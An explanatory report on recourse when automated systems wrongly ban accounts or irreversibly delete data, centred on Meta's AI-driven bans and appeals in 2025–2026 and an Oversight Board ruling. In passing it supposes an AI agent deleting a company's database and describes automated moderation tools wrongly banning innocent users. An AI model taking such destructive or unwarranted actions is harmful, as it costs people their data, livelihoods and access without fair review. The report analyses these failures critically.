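# Recourse when automated systems irreversibly destroy users' accounts and assets

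## What it means to lose an account or an asset for good

Online companies use automated systems to close accounts, delete stored data and move money. Some enforce rules against spam, fraud or abuse. Others are AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or changing account settings. All of them make mistakes. Companies can correct many of these mistakes, but some deletions and transfers are permanent. Recourse is what an affected person can use against such a decision, and it has five parts: notice, reasons, review, restoration and compensation.

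### When an action is irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody, including the company that took it, can restore the earlier state. This definition is strict, and people who study AI agents often define irreversibility differently. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

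From this, Waghmare and Sufi build five classes of actions. Actions in the first class have no effect, and those in the second can be restored. Those in the third can be compensated for, meaning that a further step reaches an acceptable equivalent with known and limited effort. Actions in the fourth class are hard to recover from, because recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. Those in the fifth are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in the fourth class. An ordinary account ban fits there because the user cannot lift it, but somebody at the company can.

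*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a looser test, which counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. By that test, photos that survive only in a backup too expensive to search are lost for good. The strict test is more useful to the person who lost the photos, because it doesn't treat recovery as impossible when someone at the company has decided it is too expensive and could change that decision.

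*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives deleting account archives and completing a financial settlement as examples of irreversible actions. Money, however, can be replaced in a way that a family's photo archive can't. A settled payment may be impossible to reverse, but an equal sum from another source serves nearly every purpose the original did, provided somebody can and will pay it.

### Access, account and data

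Users and companies often confuse three kinds of loss. The mildest is loss of access, where the owner cannot get in but everything still exists. A suspension is a temporary loss of access during which the company keeps the account and its data. It can also lock the owner out of other companies' sites. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, the owner of a disabled account also loses "Sign in with Google", which many people use to log in to such sites.

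An account is lost when it is permanently banned or disabled. The data may exist for a while afterwards, and the owner may have a copy, but a copy doesn't replace everything the account provided. Google warns that when an account is deleted, its owner loses their YouTube subscriptions, the films, games and music they bought on Google Play, and their Gmail username, which they can never use again. Even an owner who has saved every old email can no longer receive new ones at that address, including those from their bank.

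Data can be lost while the account still works. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the staff can log in as usual and find it empty. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish "destruction", where data no longer exist in any usable form, from "loss", where they may exist but the organisation responsible has lost control of them or access to them. A missing decryption key counts as a permanent loss of availability if the organisation cannot restore access from a backup. These definitions describe what happens to the organisation, whereas a banned user is locked out of data the company still holds.

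The words "disabled" and "closed" alone do not show which of the three losses has happened. Google calls an account "disabled" while its owner can still appeal, and "permanently disabled" once the owner has run out of appeals. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, calls an account "closed" while the customer can still reopen it, and "permanently closed" after that.

### From detection to purge

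The process usually starts with detection. Software checks posts, files, payments or behaviour against the company's rules, and other users send in reports. The signals can be indirect. Under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, the company can restrict users or disable their accounts for liking or saving content that breaks the rules, or for belonging to a group that Meta has removed for serious violations.

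A person or software alone then makes the decision. Data protection law has a separate category, "solely automated" decisions, for those made without meaningful human involvement. Meta counts most violations as "strikes". After five, a user may be restricted from creating content for 30 days or lose the account. A single grave violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, is enough to lose it. Meta also tries to disable some kinds of account, such as those of convicted sex offenders, as soon as it learns of them.

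The company next restricts the account, and tends to notify the owner at the same time or afterward. Google sends an email or text message "in some cases"; other owners find out, and get the explanation, when they try to sign in. Meta also notifies users at login, where it tells them whether they can request another review.

The user can then appeal, if the company allows it. An appeal is most useful when it leads to human review, in which a person with the evidence and the authority to reverse the decision examines it. Reaching that person may require a handoff, the transfer of a case from an AI agent to a human or from one staff member to another. Companies limit how many appeals users can make and how long they have to make them. Google considers at most two appeals for some violations. AARP, citing Meta's rules, reports that Facebook and Instagram users have 180 days to appeal a suspension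 and can't get another review after that.

In the meantime, the owner may be able to download the data. Google's *Update your account to meet age requirements* offers a 14-day window for accounts that don't meet the company's age requirements. But Google may refuse downloads after certain violations, including account hijacking, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. Although there are good reasons to withhold such material, refusing downloads is harsh on innocent people, because the most serious false accusations are also the most likely to make them lose their only copy of their data.

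Every closed account has a retention period, the time between closure or deletion and final erasure. AWS customers have 90 days after closing an account to reopen it, which is the only way to reach its content. They must contact AWS's support staff and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days. According to another AWS help page, when AWS itself suspends an account, it closes the account after 30 days and makes the closure permanent 60 days later. Because the two pages give different periods for recovering a closed account, a prudent customer would count on only 60 days. Domain names can be lost sooner. AWS sends daily emails for up to five days, suspends the domain name, and then, depending on the registrar, either deletes it within 30 days or releases it to the registrar.

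The last step is the purge, the final erasure of data including backups, after which restoration is impossible. It rarely happens all at once. Google Cloud, which rents out storage and computing, describes a process that begins with a deletion request. The request usually comes from the customer, but Google can also issue it automatically, for instance when a customer ends the relationship. The system first soft-deletes the data, marking it as deleted and hiding it but keeping it recoverable for up to 30 days. Google then clears the data from its active systems, generally about two months after the request, and lets the backups expire within about 180 days. It can also end recovery early by destroying the encryption key, which makes the backup copy unreadable even though it may remain on a disk for months.

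From roughly the second month to the sixth after the deletion, a copy may survive in Google's backups, but the owner has little prospect of getting it. Google keeps these backups for disasters such as the loss of a whole data center, and stores them as large combined snapshots. The deletion is therefore nearly irreversible for the owner during this period, even though it doesn't yet meet the strict definition.

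### When the purge comes before the answer

Restoration depends on how long the owner takes to notice and object, how long the company takes to decide, and how long the technical work takes. If the total exceeds the retention period, the owner can win the appeal and still get nothing back.

Restoring files can alone take up much of the recovery period. Google Cloud's file storage keeps soft-deleted files for 7 days by default. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that 10 million files can be restored an hour, so a billion files would take about four days. A customer with that many files and the default setting has about three days to discover the mistake and start restoring them.

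For personal accounts, the slow part is usually the company's decision. In *Should I make another ticket?*, an undated post on the support forum of the chat service Discord, a user banned as underage had waited nine days without an answer to an appeal and expected the account to be erased in about five more. Another user, in *My account was recently disabled for being "underage"*, waited 22 or 23 days for an appeal to succeed. If accounts were erased after 14 days, that answer would have come more than a week late. The second user also wrote that Discord does not delete an account while an appeal is open, which, if true, removes the problem. These are two anecdotes, not statements of Discord's policy, but they show that whether a user loses an account for good can depend on whether an appeal pauses deletion, and that users may have to learn that rule from each other.

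A purge does not damage all five parts of recourse equally.

| Part of recourse | What it means | After a purge |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company tells the person what it did | Still possible, but too late to save anything |
| Reasons | The company gives the rule and the facts behind its decision | Possible if the company kept its case record apart from the account |
| Review | A second examination of the decision | Weaker: the evidence may have gone with the data |
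| Restoration | The company gives back access, account and data | Impossible for the data; at most a new, empty account |
| Compensation | The company pays, or provides some other substitute | Possible, though the owner may struggle to prove what was lost |

An appeal after the purge can therefore still clear someone's name or support a claim for money, but it cannot get the data back. Without notice and reasons, the other parts of recourse hardly work even before the purge, since people cannot contest a charge they don't know about. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute describe users who feel powerless before "opaque, unexplained enforcement decisions".

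Even when a full copy exists, restoring it late can erase work done since it was made. A shop that restores last week's database, for example, can lose this week's orders. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four small text files, let a second writer change a different paragraph in each, and then undid the agent's edit by putting the old file back. This erased the second writer's work in all four cases. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. But when the second writer had changed the same line as the agent, the merge procedure left the file unchanged, so both edits remained.

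### How a good detector still bans many innocent people

A false positive is an innocent account or harmless action that a system wrongly flags as a violation. Even a very accurate detector produces a lot of them when violations are rare. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a platform has 3 billion accounts and 0.1% of them, or 3 million, break the rules. The detector catches 95% of these, which gives 2.85 million correct bans and leaves 150,000 violators in place. Of the other 2.997 billion accounts it wrongly flags only 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. That is 299,700 innocent accounts. The mistaken share of all bans is

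299,700 ÷ (2,850,000 + 299,700) ≈ 9.5%.

This detector wrongly bans 0.01% of innocent users, and 9.5% of its bans are wrong. A published error rate, including Meta's, therefore means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. The share of bans that are wrong also depends heavily on how rare violations are. If only 0.01% of accounts broke the rules and the detector stayed the same, it would make 285,000 correct bans and 299,970 wrong ones, so more than half of the banned users would be innocent.

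The same arithmetic makes appeals harder to run. If everyone in the first example appealed, a reviewer would see between nine and ten violators for each innocent person. A reviewer who rejected every appeal without reading it would be right about 90% of the time, but would wrongly reject the appeals of all 299,700 innocent people.

### Why companies automate and act fast

The most obvious reason platforms automate account removals is volume. TikTok removes around 6 million accounts a month that it believes belong to children under its minimum age (TikTok, 2026). Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 500,000 hours a month, or more than 3,000 full-time reviewers, to enforce one rule on one platform.

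Delay in disabling an account can also harm people. A hijacked account can send fraudulent messages to its owner's friends for as long as it stays open. Spammers can create accounts faster than staff can review them, so Google automatically detects and disables accounts made for abuse. Meta's *Account Integrity* calls account removal "a serious action" that should follow warnings where possible, but makes an exception for severe safety risks. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, examined Instagram posts that put a bullseye over a journalist's face. It found that Meta's failure to review the posts promptly exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". Requiring Meta to hear from the account holder before blocking him would have lengthened the delay.

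These are all reasons to restrict an account quickly, but they are much weaker reasons to purge it quickly, because once a company has blocked a hijacker or hidden a threat, the stored data can no longer reach the victim through that account. Keeping the data also has drawbacks. The company pays for storage, stolen data can hurt people long after they stopped using a service, and some material is illegal to hold. Customers who asked for deletion want it done, and Google Cloud's 180-day limit is a promise to them. A company can calculate how much a longer wait would cost. The difficulty is that one deletion pipeline may serve both customers who asked for erasure and customers still waiting for an answer to an appeal.

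## Meta's automated account bans and appeals, 2025–2026

In the summer of 2025, people in several countries found that Meta had disabled their Facebook or Instagram accounts for breaking rules they said they had followed. Only Meta holds the case files, so most public knowledge of these bans comes from the users themselves and the journalists they contacted. That sample is skewed toward wrongful bans, since users whose accounts Meta rightly closed have little reason to contact a journalist.

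### The 2025 wave

Meta accused some users of child sexual exploitation. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons* (2025) described cases from both sides of the Atlantic that had little in common except that Meta alleged a violation of its rules. In Australia, the beautician Madison Archer had spent nine years building an Instagram account for her business. In June 2025 she uploaded a video of herself with her daughter, and Meta permanently disabled the account. She appealed minutes later, and Meta rejected the appeal. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), an essay that draws on press reports of the bans, Meta restored the account only after ABC News in Australia contacted the company, and then told Archer it was sorry "that we've got this wrong".

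Archer said that a human reviewer would have seen she wasn't exploiting children. If she is right, either nobody watched the video or somebody watched it carelessly, and it's impossible to tell which from the refusal alone. One misread video is enough to close an account when the charge is this serious. The owner must then also explain her absence to customers without repeating the accusation.

In June 2025 Meta spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged "a technical error that impacted some Facebook Groups", after groups about parenting, birdwatching and gaming had received violation notices. Meta denied a wider problem, according to an August 2025 BBC report that the technology news site Slashdot quoted. By then the BBC had heard from more than 500 users, and Meta had not told the user which post broke the rules in any of the cases the BBC described. One man lost his Instagram account for a second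 time, along with his Facebook account, after the BBC asked about his case. He got Facebook back two days later but not Instagram. The group error and the account bans may have had a common cause, but nobody outside Meta has shown that they did.

The Korea Herald reported that in July 2025, following complaints, South Korea's regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, formally asked Meta for a written explanation. It also reported that Meta's Korean office apologised for the "frustration", which is not an admission that the bans were wrong.

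Users also organised petitions. The main one, *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, had about 25,500 signatures in early July 2025, more than 36,000 by August and eventually 52,000. Its organisers wanted Meta to admit the scale of the problem, give clear reasons for bans, help people recover their data and provide a working appeals process with human support. A later petition from the advocacy group People Over Platforms passed 60,000 signatures in 2026. Signature counts are a better measure of anger than of wrongful bans, because anyone can sign, including people whom Meta banned correctly, and most people who lose an account probably never hear of a petition. People Over Platforms also offers account recovery services, so it has its own interest in the issue.

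### The move to AI enforcement in March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would expand its use of software, which was already making many of its enforcement decisions. Meta (2026) described one change to customer support and one to enforcement.

The first was an AI support assistant, a chatbot inside the Facebook and Instagram apps and their help pages. It typically replies within five seconds. It can reset passwords, change profile and privacy settings, report scams, and explain why Meta removed a post and which appeals are available. Meta does not list reversing bans among its functions, so for a banned user it is at best a guide to the appeals process. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who couldn't log in.

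For the second change, Meta plans to hand more enforcement to newer AI systems over "the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Each system is to take over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests. Meta reported that in early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, which look harmless separately. Stopping takeovers matters for wrongful bans because a hijacker can break the rules in the owner's name.

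Meta's announcement also promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as appeals of account disablement. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a Meta page updated the same day, went further and listed "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of the company's expert teams. A "key role" could mean almost anything, including writing the instructions that the software follows, but somebody could check whether a person made the final decision on an appeal.

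Neither version rules out the use of software in the earlier steps. Three months earlier, Meta had said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* that its appeals process now used "AI assistance for eligible cases" to give users a decision sooner. It didn't say which cases were eligible or what the assistance involved.

### Camille Hanson

Camille Hanson and her husband Calvin teach English to non-native speakers. They run the business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. The New York Times reported her case on 21 July, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it the next day.

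Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused. "All your information will be permanently deleted," it wrote, and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision." According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never identified the post or message that had broken the rule. Hanson therefore knew that she was accused of fraud but had no specific facts to dispute, and she could hardly prove that nothing in years of posts and messages had deceived anyone.

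After the Times asked Meta about the case, the company restored the account. It emailed Hanson to apologize for the mistake and say that it had looked again and found that her activity did follow the rules on fraud and deception. The facts about her account had not changed since her appeal, which suggests that the first review was automatic or superficial.

### Athenia Rodney

Meta banned Athenia Rodney in 2025, and she got her account back only after the Times took up her case in 2026. Rodney leads JuneteenthNY, a group that has commemorated the end of slavery in the United States for 17 years. Meta accused her of sharing child exploitation material and closed six of her personal and business accounts on Facebook and Instagram. *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the Times report in detail. In the notice quoted there, Meta said its technology had both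 found that the account, or activity on it, didn't follow the rules and taken action as a result.

Rodney searched the group's photo archive for anything that could have set off the software and found nothing. Then she remembered that shortly before the ban Meta had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, though she lives in Atlanta. She changed her passwords, but the accounts stayed closed. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Better Business Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission, contacted a state consumer protection office, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of it worked. Sponsors who looked the group up online found an account with 500 followers, and some doubted that it was a real organisation with a long history.

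Rodney's case is the hardest to classify. Meta investigated after the Times contacted it and concluded that hackers had got into her account. It restored the JuneteenthNY account but maintained that the ban had been correct, because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. Meta may be right in a narrow sense, since it had to block the account at once if someone was using it to spread abuse material. But the hacker was the reason for the block, so Meta had no reason to keep the account closed once Rodney could show who she was. Meta already had reason to suspect a break-in, since it had sent her the login warnings itself.

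The Times had raised five accounts with Meta. The company found that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason, while hackers had taken over the other two. Meta's classification therefore gives two wrongful bans, although four of the five owners had done nothing wrong. Journalists picked these accounts, so neither number can be used to estimate Meta's error rate. But if Meta also classifies bans of hacked accounts as correct in its published figures, its count of mistakes leaves out people like Rodney.

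Meta has restored accounts much later than its notices implied was possible. Roberto Suarez, an Instagram influencer with more than 500,000 followers, got his photos, followers and messages back after months without the account. Meta then suspended him again over an alleged copyright violation, which he denied, and reinstated him soon after the Times asked about that suspension too. In his case, at least, the "permanent" deletion that Meta announced to users had disabled the account but not yet erased its data. AARP reports that Meta says it cannot restore accounts it disabled for severe violations, but Meta restored the account of Rodney's group even though the accusation against Rodney was among the most severe.

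### Jasmine Ault

On 24 September 2026, Meta closed three accounts belonging to Jasmine Ault, of Toronto: a Facebook account she had held for 20 years, an Instagram account dating from 2011, and an Instagram account for her dog. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that the only explanation she received was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She requested a review, and Meta's chatbot told her that the request had been unsuccessful and that the account was "permanently disabled".

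CBC News also interviewed Ault. According to SmarterArticles' summary of CBC's account, she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal, and Meta closed her case within minutes of her submitting the appeal and allowed no further appeal. She works in marketing and had used social media to attract consulting clients, so she no longer had a portfolio to show them. She also couldn't tell her friends that she hadn't blocked them.

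Ault then tried to reach a person by paying US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a monthly subscription that Meta launched in 2023 with a promise of direct access to customer support. According to CBC, the "enhanced support" she got was another chatbot, which closed her ticket on the ground that she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

Other Meta Verified subscribers had the same problem, though some were dealing with human representatives. Perez (2025), in *Meta users say paying for Verified support has been useless*, reported during the first ban wave that some subscribers were getting little or no help from Meta's representatives. Jennifer Gaskell, who runs a travel agency in Whitby, Ontario, also subscribed. Meta had suspended her business account in the summer of 2025 for alleged nudity, and it was still suspended in February 2026, when CP24 published *Ontario Instagram users frustrated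 after they say their accounts were wrongfully suspended* (2026). Gábor Lukács, a Canadian campaigner for air passengers' rights, reached Meta's support service about a restriction on his Facebook page, but he told Global News that the service could not find out why Meta had imposed it. BNN Bloomberg describes a user who recovered an account through Meta Verified, but Meta then disabled it again.

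Lukács's experience suggests that adding more human agents would not be enough, because agents who can neither see the reason for a restriction nor lift it can't provide human review. Charging users for a way to get Meta's mistakes corrected also creates a bad incentive, because the company then earns money from making them, even if nobody there intends that.

#### What nobody outside Meta knows about her case

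Meta has not publicly named the rule that Ault's account broke. When The Canadian Press sent questions, the company pointed to its support announcement instead of answering them directly. It did not reply to CBC's requests for comment.

Ault suspects a hacker. She found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban, and Meta had associated her phone number with a person in India. She also hadn't posted on Facebook for years, so a recent post of her own is less likely to have caused the ban. This fits the pattern of Rodney's case. But the login attempts may have failed, and the phone number could have been linked to the wrong person through a clerical mix-up or because it was recycled. Software may also have misclassified something old, or she may have broken a rule without realising it.

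It is also unclear why Meta closed the two Instagram accounts. Its explanation concerned Facebook, so it may have closed the others because of a link between the accounts, but that is a guess. Nobody has established whether Ault's data still exist. The Canadian Press first wrote that Meta had "deleted" the accounts and later that it had "deactivated" them, while TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* ran under the words "Memories lost forever". Hanson and Suarez both recovered accounts that Meta had told them, or seemed to tell them, were gone, so Ault's data may still be on a server.

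Meta could probably find out why an account had been suspended, at least if the account was prominent. In October 2026 it explained why Instagram had suspended accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta's engineers found that the accounts' "reading" activity had set off a security system, and the company attributed the suspension to a tool using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The accounts' owners could hardly have guessed this trigger from a list of forbidden posts.

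### Do people decide the appeals?

Meta rejected Ault's appeal within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that its staff make the final decision. Other users describe similarly quick rejections. In The Daily Wire's *This mom's last post was a family walk*, a woman named Ashley, whose private Instagram account had about 200 followers, said Meta denied her appeal in six minutes. A reader who wrote to AARP was permanently banned within minutes of appealing. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), Levi Beers described a Facebook ban in January 2026 and an unsuccessful review that he believed involved no meaningful human examination.

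These reports don't establish whether people reviewed the appeals. A refusal within minutes makes a careful review of a 14-year-old account very unlikely, but a person can still look at one flagged image and press "reject" in well under six minutes. Hanson's week-long wait is little evidence of human review, because the appeal may have spent that time in a queue. Meta made its statement in March 2026, so Archer's refusal in 2025 and Beers's in January don't contradict it. Of the refusals within minutes, only Ault's clearly came afterwards.

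Both sides could also be telling the truth. Software might reject some appeals as ineligible before any employee sees them, so that people make the final decision only on the rest. Or an employee might approve the software's recommendations in batches, which would fit Meta's wording but give no one a real second review. Constantin's article describes the March plan as giving AI the appeals too, which goes beyond what Meta wrote, and reports that the company laid off thousands of employees months later, including some who had done this work. With fewer reviewers, each appeal would get less time unless the number of appeals also fell.

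Meta's records could show whether employees meaningfully review appeals. For a single case such as Ault's, it would be enough to know when the appeal arrived, whether an employee opened it, what that employee saw, what the software had recommended and who entered the decision. For the system as a whole, an outside auditor could check the same entries for a random sample of refused appeals and measure how often reviewers overrule the software. If they almost never do, either the software is extremely accurate or the reviewers are approving its decisions without checking them. The auditor could find out which by submitting appeals from accounts known to be innocent, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many succeed.

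If Meta published even the total number of appeals and reviewers, outsiders could estimate how much time reviewers have for each appeal. In a hypothetical case where 100 reviewers had to decide 100,000 appeals in an eight-hour day, each would have under 29 seconds per appeal, too little time to read much of a 20-year account. Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company's account enforcement in June 2026 for a lack of transparency and consistency, but it cannot compel Meta to publish such data.

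### What Meta's error figures count

Meta's main defence is that it makes few mistakes, and fewer than before. It has published several figures to support this, but they measure different things.

Meta's least flattering estimate of its own mistakes came from Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, in January 2025. He wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these actions might have been mistakes. Like the 9.5% in the made-up example of the accurate detector, this is a share of removals. At that rate, every million removals would include 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes. The estimate covers only content, so it doesn't show how often Meta wrongly disabled whole accounts, which deprives users of all their posts rather than one. In May 2025 Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by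 about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The wave of account bans began soon afterwards.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This figure divides the mistakes by everything users posted, nearly all of which was never in danger of removal, so it does not represent a hundredfold improvement on "one to two in ten".

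Some illustrative arithmetic makes the difference plain. Suppose Meta removes 5 million pieces of content a day, or 450 million in a 90-day quarter, and is wrong about one in five. That is 90 million mistakes. If users produced 200 billion pieces of content in the same quarter, the share of all content wrongly removed is

90 million ÷ 200 billion = 0.045%.

A system as bad as Kaplan's upper estimate would therefore easily pass the 0.1% test. The test is also generous, since 0.1% of 200 billion posts is 200 million. Meta may well have improved since 2024, but this figure is not evidence of that, and it again measures content rather than accounts.

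In the same report, Meta disclosed that a bug had increased false positives (harmless items it wrongly acted against) by more than 100% "during a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Since the figure appears alongside the 0.1%, it presumably describes content too. Meta gave neither the starting number nor the length of the period, so readers can't calculate how many people the bug affected. It also didn't say there whether it had found and reversed the mistakes without waiting for appeals, though a company that has traced a burst of errors to one bug can usually identify the decisions made while it was active.

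The newest figure, and the one most relevant to the dispute about AI, dates from July 2026, when Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. As reported, Roberts didn't give the staff's error rate, so the tools could be wrong in 8.7 of every 100 removals (if staff were wrong in 10) or in 0.87 (if staff were wrong in 1). Nor did he specify whether a missed violation counts as a mistake, or whether the comparison included any account bans. Even on the most favourable reading, a tool that errs 13% less often per decision would make about as many mistakes in total as the staff did if it made 15% more decisions, and more mistakes if it made more decisions than that.

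Roberts added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times had raised. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the new systems for those bans, but a poor answer to the users, since AI banned their accounts either way. The 13% figure also doesn't show whether the new tools improve on the older ones, because it compares the new tools with people. Roberts addressed only what had banned the accounts, although Hanson had complained as much about who refused her appeal.

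None of these figures gives the share of account bans that are wrong. The share that Meta reverses on appeal would be too low an estimate as long as some wrongful bans are upheld. Until the Times called, Hanson's ban would have counted as reviewed and upheld.

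## The Oversight Board's first ruling on an account ban

Users whom Meta bans cannot appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation. The Board's members are prominent people from universities, the media and civil society. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, and Quartz (2026) reported in May that the company had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it does not have to adopt them.

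Under the Oversight Board's charter and bylaws, users can appeal to it about a removed post but not about a disabled account, even if they lose every photo in it. In a comment to the Board, one user described trying anyway and learning that the case was ineligible because Meta had disabled the whole page. In January 2026 the Board took up an account ban for the first time, as a pilot, after Meta referred the case. Users still had no right to appeal their bans to the Board when it ruled on 4 June, and it announced no such right when it took another account case on 2 December. Courthouse News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans*, an Agence France-Presse report, prematurely calls the Board "a last resort" for banned users.

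### The account and the journalist

The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta permanently disabled in 2025. Meta referred five of the account's posts to the Oversight Board. Two showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Another used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The last showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, alleged that they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

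Meta removed the last two posts soon after they went up. It dealt with the attacks on the journalist only after she complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice passed her complaints to internal teams. The first time, Meta removed the post with the sexual slur and gave the account a strike. It identified the two bullseye posts as threats only the second time. It then disabled the account and others linked to the same man, two of which had also targeted her.

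The Board upheld the ban. It found the threats credible, saw no sign that they were figurative and found no public interest in leaving them up. It heard from the journalist, who said that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, but it had no statement from him. Some of her evidence remains confidential for her safety, so outsiders can't check all of the Board's reasoning. Even so, the two bullseye posts alone make a strong case under Meta's published rule on threats.

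The Board warned against reading its decision as a "blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans accounts. Another reason for caution is that Meta chose the case. A company is unlikely to refer a ban it knows was a mistake, and it can't refer one it hasn't noticed. The ruling therefore doesn't show how often bans like Camille Hanson's happen.

### Two ways to lose an account

Meta's reviewers judge case by case whether a single violation is "egregious" enough for a permanent ban. Otherwise, Meta disables an account when it accumulates enough strikes, with a separate threshold for severe ones. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta doesn't give them for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for more severe violations in posts more than four years old. The account in this case was close to the strike threshold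 when Meta found the threats and banned it for those instead.

Users would struggle to work this out for themselves. The Oversight Board had to combine two of Meta's policies with three explanatory pages to get the full picture, and it found that some of them contradicted each other. The 30-day restriction starts at five strikes according to one page but at ten according to another, so a user with six strikes can't tell whether it should already apply.

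Instagram users are worse off, because the published list of restrictions applies only to Facebook, where Meta suspends repeat offenders for increasing periods. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations, and only stops them from broadcasting live for a time. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so the owner of a smaller account may go from warnings to a permanent ban without any real penalty in between.

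It did not work on the man in this case either. Meta restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. If those seven periods did not overlap, he spent at least 210 days unable to broadcast, but he could still post pictures. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only temporarily. This would have stopped the posts while still letting an innocent owner in the same position reach old photos and contacts during a dispute. Skeadas and colleagues also recommend "time outs" before permanent bans, partly because users are more likely to notice an explanation of the rules when it comes with a penalty.

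The Board found that Meta lacked a clear framework for banning accounts after a single violation, where mistakes do the most damage. Meta's reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which are so broad that two reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same facts. Board member Michael McConnell adds in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the difference between an "egregious" violation, which can end an account at once, and a "severe" one, which counts as a strike, is unclear. The Board asked for more detailed criteria but not a rigid checklist, since a reviewer who applied one mechanically could miss a real threat. It also wanted Meta to have the option of a long, fixed suspension where there are mitigating factors, whereas at present Meta must either ban the account or leave it to the strike system.

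### What 750 comments can show

The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments that met its terms. The case was about threats to a journalist, but most comments came from people who had lost their own accounts and either didn't know why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, that they had no way to appeal, or that they couldn't download their content. Board members have heard similar complaints since 2020.

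These comments can't be used to estimate how many bans are wrong. Commenting was voluntary, and people with a grievance had the most reason to write. Some may have broken the rules and denied it. There were also very few comments compared with the billions of accounts that Meta disables every year, according to McConnell, though most of those are presumably fake. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa, submitted figures with the same weakness. In 2025, 74% of the requests to its helpdesk concerned content moderation, suspended accounts or suspended activities, but people contact a helpdesk because something has gone wrong.

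The comments are better evidence of how the process can fail, because one true story is enough to show a gap. An American user told the Oversight Board that Meta had suspended a Facebook account over child exploitation and restored it after accepting that the accusation was false, but left the linked Instagram account disabled with no way to appeal. Another commenter, Yissel, lost an Instagram account more than 15 years old over copyright complaints. The rights holder withdrew the complaints and Yissel sent Meta the retractions, but the account stayed closed. Meta could check both stories against its records. If they are true, Meta needs a procedure for lifting every ban that rests on a discredited accusation and another for reopening a case when new evidence arrives, neither of which the Board's principles expressly require.

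### Reasons, appeals and human review

The Oversight Board set out principles for social media companies in general. It said they should explain which violations lead to gradual penalties and which to an immediate ban, publish the thresholds, and say where the rules differ between their platforms. When they penalise a user, they should promptly name the rule, the penalty and how to appeal, and disclose whether automation or a government request played a part.

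Users should also keep access to the reasons for a ban, for example through a dashboard that still works after the account is disabled. Instagram users normally find their violations in a section of the app called "Account status", but SMEX reports that several suspended users could not open it. The Board asked companies to name the rule and keep a history of violations, but did not expressly require them to identify the offending post. Hanson's notice had named only the rule.

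The Board wanted users who appeal to be able to explain in writing why a decision is wrong. It saw no point in an appeal that puts the same inputs through the same automated process again. It thought AI could help with reviews, but that companies should prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation has led to a ban.

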